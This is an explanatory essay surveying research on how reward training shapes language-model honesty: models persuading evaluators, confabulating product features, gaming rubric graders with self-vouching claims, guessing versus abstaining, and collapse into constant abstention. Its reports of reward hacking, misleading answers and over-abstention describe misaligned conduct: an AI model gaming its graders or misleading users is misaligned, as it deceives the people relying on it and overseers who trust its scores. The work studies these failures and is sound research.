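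The re-run undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, since a developer would normally let a model read the text it is questioned on. But the original experiment is still relevant to cases in which neither the model nor the grader has the facts, as with the Aldersby fire. A model in that position can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive, and the evaluators' judgments suggest that this one did. Once the model and the grader both had the story, the model could get more reward by being right.

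Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. Their corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and they didn't measure whether those answers had become more convincing. The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, and a tight limit on program length may have pushed the model towards dense code that is hard to check.

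### Claims about a feature that nobody listed

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what information the model had. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the prices of three products. An AI assistant has a product sheet. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to find the feature there. Another language model then sorted the assistant's answers by what they claimed about the feature.

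The assistant was Llama-3-8b, a small open model. Each cell in the table shows the share of its answers before and after RLHF that aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

| Feature on the product sheet | Answer claims it is present | Answer treats it as unknown | Answer claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not listed | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
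| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The bottom row shows a large increase in plainly false claims. In the middle row, any definite claim is a confabulation, whether or not it is true. The assistant made such a claim 37.7% of the time before the reward training and 90.3% of the time after.

Training raised the odds of a positive claim about 21-fold when the sheet didn't mention the feature and about 16-fold when the sheet listed it as absent.

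More than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating. This isn't surprising, because a customer who is wrongly told that the cheapest phone supports 5G has no reason to complain until the phone arrives, and immediate ratings are collected before then.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, unsupported claims became much more common after training, but it is less clear that each one also became more convincing. The researchers estimated how much various habits of the assistant harmed evaluators who acted on its advice. An unverified claim reduced the value of their choice by 0.58 on the researchers' scale before training and 0.53 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The harm from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose from 0.49 to 0.89. An assistant palters, for example, when it praises a fund's past returns without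 mentioning its risks.

Those estimates rely on an LLM judge to decide which answers contained unverified claims or paltering, and people hardly agree on such labels. Liang and colleagues tested this in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. Agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. The LLM judge matched the majority of participants 70–90% of the time, but that means little when the participants barely agreed with each other. The shares in the table are more trustworthy because the judge only had to identify what an answer claimed about one feature.

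Based on the same labels, the habit seems to have spread only weakly beyond the shopping task, where unverified claims increased by 55.6%. They increased by about 9.4% on a set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of AI assistant, and by 4.2% on political questions.

### Did the assistant stop caring what was true?

The title *Machine Bullshit* refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay without experiments, argues that RLHF produces this indifference by design, because the reward measures how satisfied people are and truth has no effect on it. That is too strong, since a grader that catches even a few errors gives true answers some advantage. Researchers can test for indifference by comparing a model's claims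 with what it appears to know.

Liang and colleagues designed a measure for this, the Bullshit Index. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal estimate, p. They also recorded what it claimed in its answer to the customer, y, as 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. If the claims follow the estimates closely, r is near 1 and the index is near 0. If the claims have nothing to do with the estimates, r is near 0 and the index is near 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of its estimate would also have an index near 0, because like Frankfurt's liar it would have to track the truth.

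After RLHF the index was 0.285 higher. Training could have distorted the model's estimates, raising the number of products it rated as likely to have the feature. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing cases with similar internal estimates before and after training. If only the estimates had changed, the model would have made positive claims about as often as before in these cases. It made them much more often, especially when the estimate was low. The researchers conclude that training mainly loosened the tie between the model's claims and its estimates, rather than making the estimates less accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar pattern when they probed models that had learned to bluff on logic puzzles.

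But the index can also rise because a model starts making claims at a lower level of confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% to four phones supporting 5G. If it claims 5G for only the first two, the index is 0.01. If it claims 5G for the first three, the index rises to 0.35, even though those are still the phones with the highest probabilities. That increase is bigger than the one Liang and colleagues found, so a lower confidence threshold could account for their result without any indifference to the truth.

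The shopping results fit this reading quite well. An indifferent assistant would claim the feature equally often whatever the product sheet listed, but the trained assistant claimed it 97.8% of the time when it was present, 84.5% when it was unlisted and 67.9% when it was absent.

Researchers also do not always find hidden knowledge behind a model's errors. A probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained programming model, it did little better than chance. The probe may have been the wrong tool, or the model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

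### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

An appealing style should influence a grade less when the judge follows a written rubric than when it gives a general rating. Developers write a list of criteria for each question, for example that an answer about pregnancy should mention a particular change in the blood. An LLM judge marks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share met, weighted by importance.

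Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. They had three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the same answers, and counted the new credit that all three rejected.

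| Share of new credit that all three checkers rejected | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the model increasingly earned credit for things its answers didn't contain. For instance, the grader treated partly met requirements as fully met, or credited claims that the answers only hinted at. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes far less often.

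Stronger grading therefore greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. It is hard to tell how much remained. In a separate comparison with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the three models checking it, so some of the credit those models rejected may have been deserved.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On medical questions, the weak grader's score for the largest model rose to 72%. A stronger grader's score for the same answers peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger grader's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the weak grader's scores rose.

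Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single way of exploiting it would always work. The drop on science questions shrank to 16–18 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how probable those answers were without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric rewards. With a weak grader, it stopped rising midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' score peaked, while the weak grader's own score was still rising. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't reveal this kind of failure, but this test requires new answers from the model, so their proof doesn't rule it out.

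### Answers that vouch for themselves

In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and New York University first trained a small model on answers from a larger one, which had the rubrics and instructions to score as highly as possible. They then used an LLM judge to reward the small model's own answers. After 600 steps of this, 75.2% of its answers to science questions mentioned the rubric or praised their own correctness, structure or length.

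One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model described a derivation without giving one, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A differently trained model gave actual formulas and scored 0.648. When Wang and colleagues told the same judge not to give credit for such assurances alone, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

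Anybody who read these answers could see that the derivation was missing, so the answers were unlikely to convince a person. The model had learned what convinced one particular judge. Wen's trained model, by contrast, misled human evaluators with its arguments, even though their judgments had played no direct part in its training.

The training method also mattered. When the small model instead learned to match the larger model's word probabilities while writing its own answers, only 1.7% of its later answers contained such assurances, and regrading barely changed its score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's full answers already included some of these assurances and that the reward made them more common, much as a few cheats in the *Countdown-Code* training data led to habitual cheating. But the instruction to score highly can't be the only cause of undeserved credit, because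 in another run without it, the model learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't provide.

### When fuller answers contain more errors

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly could reward false claims if the rubric gave little weight to accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 13,000 criteria from their rubrics by what the judge had to check. Checking whether an answer included something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a safety warning, made up 90.2% of the weight, while checking whether its claims were correct made up 3.6%.

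They then compared the medical model before and after training with the strong grader. The three more capable models preferred the trained version's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained version's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

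Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, but the model didn't necessarily become less reliable per claim. Scores depended on the number of errors in an answer, and an answer with one or two minor errors was supposed to get a 5, while one with three or four false claims was supposed to get a 3. The drop therefore amounts to roughly one more error per answer, in answers that had become nearly three times as long.

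Mahmoud and colleagues also followed the same questions through training. As an answer met more of the rubric's criteria for including something, it tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to the rubric score (−0.01). This evidence suggests that the rubric encouraged the model to say more and that some of what it added was wrong, so a patient who acts on the whole answer still faces more errors.

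These are only correlations, but *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed the reward while keeping the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same collection of medical questions. When the model was rewarded for coverage alone, GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

Ryu and colleagues then added a second score, precision, which is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. They combined the two scores with a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either score is low. With equal weights and 60% coverage, raising precision from 10% to 40% raises the reward from 0.17 to 0.48. Under the new reward, the model covered about as much of the rubric in answers less than half as long, and GPT-5.4 chose them over the original model's answers 68.0% of the time.

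That is good evidence that the one-sided reward caused much of the damage. But precision mixes correctness with brevity, so the higher preference rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing false claims. Also, an LLM judged whether each sentence was correct, and it could have marked a false sentence correct because it sounded right.

### Would a frontier model do the same?

All of these before-and-after experiments used models far smaller than the ones most people talk to. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with the weak grader on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger models gave better answers, but the share of undeserved new credit still rose by about 25 points at every size. Even the 32-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026, and each version was trained only once.

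The leading companies can also afford better graders than GPT-4o-mini, but cost still matters because a grader has to score every answer the model writes during training. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost at least 20 times as much per token as their weak one, so they used it only for periodic checks.

Reward training can make models more accurate too. Wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% in Chandna and colleagues' corrected model, which used a reward model trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical models improved on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with the strong grader, and to 0.29 with the weak one before slipping to 0.28. However, HealthBench favors these models because about three-quarters of its weight also goes to what an answer includes.

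Instructions, like training, can lead models to make unsupported claims. Liang and colleagues instructed several commercial models to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests. Without any further training, unverified claims increased by about 26% in GPT-4o mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Chandna and colleagues criticise Wen's experiment but accept that optimising for user feedback has led deployed AI systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from standard RLHF, in which annotators give the ratings. A developer can give annotators the source material and time to read it, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up in a chat window has often asked the question because they don't know the answer.

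## Does paying for "I don't know" stop the guessing?

Even a grader that catches every error can reward guessing. The usual score on a factual test is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A model that has narrowed the date of the Aldersby fire to five market days has a 20% chance of a point if it picks one. A wrong date and "I don't know" both earn zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove in their *Nature* paper that when abstentions and errors both earn zero, abstaining is never the best policy, however unsure the model is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

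Ranking models by accuracy can therefore put the less reliable one first. Of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful answer and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors, so an answer with an invented date could still score higher than "I don't know".

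### A price for being wrong

A different rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. A model that is right with probability p scores p on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, guessing one of the five market days scores 0.2 on average, while abstaining scores 0.75. A model that is 90% sure of the date should still give it.

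Examiners more often subtract points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, the incentives are the same as before when

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, L is 3. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns the first rule's scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 into the second rule's 1, 0 and −3. The guess among market days now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so abstaining is still better, and the model should still answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This assumes that the grader catches every error.

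The best threshold depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. They propose an open rubric, which states the grading rule in the question itself, for example by adding that abstaining earns 75% credit. Under a closed rubric, the question doesn't mention how the grader treats errors.

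When the researchers used an open rubric, telling both OpenAI models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate also rose, to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the ordinary test because it abstained so often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

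### Four models with and without a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. A model choosing at random among five market days would pick the same day twice only one time in five.

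The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with this check. With no penalty, the score is simply accuracy.

| | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
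| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models under ordinary scoring, so a company competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1, it improved every score. The error rate is the difference between the first two columns. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% to 9% of questions, while its correct answers fell by 10 points. The check is therefore worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. GPT-5's errors fell by 30 points and its correct answers by 7, so the check would be worthwhile there if an error did more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

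When the question stated the rule, the technique helped in every case, even with no penalty. But with no penalty, the instruction was never to abstain, so the researchers had the models choose the better of their two answers instead. The small gains in that case therefore show the benefit of a second attempt, not of abstaining.

Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, for example, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, but without the check all four had negative average scores at those penalties, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

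Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when a test announces a penalty but still guess when a user asks when the corn exchange burned down. The consistency check can also miss guesses, because a model that answers 9 March every time will pass it.

### Three rewards instead of two

Developers can also use this kind of rule as the training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave small models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-way reward, which gave −1 for anything except a correct answer. They used GRPO, which favours the above-average answers in each group.

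If a group contains only wrong dates and abstentions, the two-way reward gives them all −1, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-way reward scores the abstentions higher. If the group also contains correct dates, those score highest, and Wei and colleagues report that abstentions became rarer in such groups during training. The reward alone doesn't guarantee this, because in a group with one correct date, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.625 and the abstention still scores above it.

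The researchers tested the models on four sets of questions, with and without documents retrieved for each question. The table gives the average shares of right and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions.

| | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32.1% right, 53.1% wrong | 36.7% right, 63.3% wrong | 31.0% right, 20.5% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7% right, 54.1% wrong | 52.2% right, 47.7% wrong | 44.4% right, 18.8% wrong |
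| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 22.7% right, 61.4% wrong | 28.6% right, 70.6% wrong | 18.6% right, 12.9% wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6% right, 46.5% wrong | 47.9% right, 50.1% wrong | 37.6% right, 14.6% wrong |

The paper's headline result is for Llama with documents on one of the four sets, where errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way reward produced 60.3% right answers on the same questions, so allowing abstention still meant losing some correct answers. Across the table, the three-way reward reduced correct answers by 6 to 10 points and errors by 29 to 58 points compared with the two-way reward, which seems a very good trade for most factual questions.

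In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, r, while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option.

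| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

A random choice among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model did. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen answered 10.3% of questions wrong, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model without the option to abstain. But its correct answers fell from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost one correct answer for every error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

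When abstaining earned 0.3 points, Granite abstained on every question and so averaged 0.3 points per question. That is better than the roughly −0.06 the untrained model would have averaged by answering everything. Always abstaining isn't the best policy, though, because Granite could separate some of its right answers from its wrong ones. When abstaining earned 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 15% of all the questions right.

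On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", which teaches a model to abstain whether or not it could have answered correctly. After the reward training, that version got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% and 54% for the untrained model. They present this as a success, but the version without the extra step got 66% right and 34% wrong. The extra step thus went with 31 points fewer correct answers and only 8 points fewer errors, although the two versions also had different abstention rewards.

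### Credit for saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" gives the reader nothing to act on. An editor would find it more useful to know that the date is missing because nobody has checked the local paper. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded such explanations for questions that lack the information needed to answer them. One of their examples asks for x² + y without defining y.

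On an unanswerable question, their model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. A small language model judged this using a reference explanation. On an answerable question, their model received 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. A separate reward covered the format.

The researchers started from a model with 3 billion parameters. Training raised the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on in their main test from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share of cases in which it correctly explained what was missing from 0.6% to 55.1%. On answerable questions, its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its rate of wrongly abstaining rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. A version trained without unanswerable questions did better on the answerable ones, getting 67.5% right and wrongly abstaining on 0.5%.

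The −1 penalty kept the model from abstaining too much. Without it, the model wrongly abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. But the penalty also applies when a model admits it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question. The Aldersby fire has a date, so a model would lose a point for admitting it didn't know the date, but none for making one up. This reward therefore trains a model to notice defective questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

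### Why some models stop answering

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, also saw a model collapse into constant abstention, this time with the fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for an error pushes the model towards abstaining, and they outnumbered the groups in which abstentions competed with correct answers. In one run with small batches of questions, the model soon abstained on everything. All its responses then earned the same reward, which left GRPO with no reward differences to train on.

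This explains why a model abstains on questions it can't answer, but not why it stops answering those it can. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace the second problem to a general tendency to answer, shared across questions. Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and it earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 3 for an error. Each easy question earns 0.6 points on average and each hard one −2.2, so answering everything loses an average of 0.8 points per question. If training lowers the general tendency to answer, the model stops answering the easy questions as well as the hard ones.

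Ideally, the model would then start answering the easy questions again. But when it answers with probability a, the effect of a small change in its tendency to answer is proportional to a × (1 − a). That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and close to zero below that, so the reward can barely move a model that has nearly stopped answering. RLHF usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, which should pull it back, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor.

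The researchers tested the theory on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a set of 500 questions that it reliably answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model continued to answer the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly, but began again after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers ran the larger model only once. They had also built the question mix so that answering everything would lose points.

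A collapse like this can look like progress, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer would need to track both the model's score and how often it answers.

GRPO can also undo the developer's choice of penalty. Once abstaining is common, a typical group might contain seven abstentions and one answer. Because standard GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread, a 9-point penalty for an error then has the same effect as a 1-point penalty. The effective threshold for answering moves to 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended.

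Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse because answering everything may not have lost points on the questions they were trained on, especially with documents available. That probably isn't the whole explanation. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen with the two-way reward, it answered nearly everything from memory and got only about 35% right on the set behind their headline result. With the three-way reward, it abstained on about two-thirds of that set, not all of it. The theory requires questions to share a limited kind of internal signal, and nobody has shown how closely ordinary models meet that condition.

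### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Gao and colleagues' solution is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If at least one answer in a question's group is correct, they assume the model can answer the question, so errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1. To delay the pressure to abstain, they use a simpler reward for half of the questions in the first stage of training. On these questions, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. In the second stage, the new reward applies to every question.

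The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on general questions like those in its training data and on biomedical questions, which it had not trained on.

| Training | General: right / wrong / abstained | Biomedical: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0% | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0% |
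| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8% |

KARL recovered many of the correct answers that the fixed reward had lost, but it also made more errors. Gao and colleagues compare the methods with a reliability score that gives nothing to a model that always abstains. By that score, KARL does better than the fixed reward on all four question sets for Llama and on three of the four for Qwen2.5 7B. With a penalty of 1 per error, KARL still scores higher for Llama in both columns of the table. With a penalty of 3, it scores lower on the general questions, averaging −0.07 while the fixed reward averages just above zero. For Qwen2.5 7B, KARL scores lower on those questions even with a penalty of 1. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false claims might reasonably prefer the fixed reward.

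KARL's test for knowledge can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model writes eight answers, each picked at random from five market days, at least one will be right 83% of the time. The reward then treats the date as known and penalizes the model for abstaining. With all 365 days to choose from, the chance of a lucky guess falls to about 2%, so the problem is worst for questions with few plausible answers.

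### Training confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold after training, and the system withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it. The same model could then serve a pub quiz with a threshold of 0.5 and a hospital with a threshold of 0.95.

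To reward honest confidence, the researchers use the Brier rule, which gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one, where c is the confidence the model reports. A model guessing among five market days has a 20% chance of being right. It scores 0.84 on average if it reports 20%, the highest average possible, but only 0.35 if it reports 90%.

Under the Brier rule alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong date, report 0% confidence and earn the full point. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for correct answers, which they set at 2 points. They prove that this reward must be worth more than 1 point for greater accuracy to raise the score at every level of confidence.

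In the smaller model, the share of questions answered above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model ended up answering 98%, with 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the results don't show that a model could learn to state it reliably in words. A program graded the responses using reference answers, which don't exist for most claims a newsroom handles.

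### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes recent figures for a set of difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones equally, and abstaining does not change it. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

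Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 70% |

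Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 per error, it would score about 2, barely above the zero a model would get by always abstaining, while Gemini 4 Carbon would still score about 45. This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told about the larger penalty.

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 70% means that when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 70% of the time instead of abstaining. The rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong, and it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, for a rate of 25%. If it learns the answers to 20 of those 30, its rate doubles to 50%, although it still gets only 10 wrong.

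A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly, either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. In their 2025 announcement, Kalai and colleagues note that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Among current models, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Since it isn't among the top three for net score, it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

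Frontier models have improved a lot on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy, and the top score on the new version is now 54.

Abstention now also counts slightly towards a headline ranking. The latest Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests, and gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model like Gemini 4 Carbon would gain from guessing only when it was at least about 60% sure, whereas if only accuracy counted, it would gain from guessing whenever it had any chance of being right.

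### Answers that hedge

"The exchange may have burned down on 9 March 1871" falls between a plain assertion and an abstention, and grading it as either causes problems. A lenient compromise, which gives full credit when a hedged date is right and treats a wrong one as an abstention, is worse. If abstaining earns t = 0.75, a hedged guess among five equally likely market days earns an average of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, more than abstaining does. A model trained on that rule would learn to put "may have" in front of every claim.

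If the grader ignores the hedge and marks the date right or wrong, training does not reward the model for using words like "may" honestly. If it counts every hedged answer as an abstention, it gives no credit for useful information, such as which week's newspapers a reader should look at first. An LLM judge may not apply these rules consistently, and Che and colleagues warn that their confidence training would be weakened if the judge gave credit for hedged wording.

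Confidence is easier to grade when it is given as a number than as a hedge such as "may have". Artificial Analysis (2026) scores each question in its Decision Index, a ranking of models that make choices, from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below, with the exact score depending on the model's confidence. Two of the tests in the index also word the "I don't know" option in ten different ways, which should make it harder for a model to do well by learning one stock phrase.

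Grading confidence without also grading correctness would be a mistake. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could invent every answer, attach 0% confidence to each and have no calibration error. They also note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings. A wrong date marked "10% confident" could still mislead those users.

A writer can also hedge by claiming less, as a newsroom does when it replaces an exact date with "in the spring of 1871". Most tests don't reward this. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong grading ignores good habits such as leaving out doubtful details, though AA-Omniscience at least separates partial answers from wrong ones.

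None of these scores depends on where a date came from. A well-calibrated model trained on many copies of a misprinted date may still report it with 95% confidence. Readers know how far to trust such a model in general, but they have no source to check the date of the fire against.

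## Does requiring citations make claims better supported?

Requiring a model to cite sources gives readers something to check, but the model can cite a source without having any evidence. Suppose it writes, "The Corn Exchange in Aldersby burned down on 9 March 1871 (*Aldersby Herald*, 10 March 1871, p. 2). A clerk had knocked over a lamp." Whether the citation makes this answer better supported depends on whether the source exists, supports the claim attached to it, and is reliable, and on whether every claim that needs a source has one.

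### How an answer can pass one test and fail the next

| What an editor finds | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The *Herald* published no issue on 10 March 1871. | None | Existence |
| Page 2 exists, but it is about cattle prices. | Existence | Support |
| Page 2 gives the date of the fire, but the answer has no source for the clerk and the lamp. | Existence, support | Completeness |
| The model adds a guidebook that mentions the lamp, but the guidebook was repeating a story from the pub. | Existence, support, completeness | Reliability |

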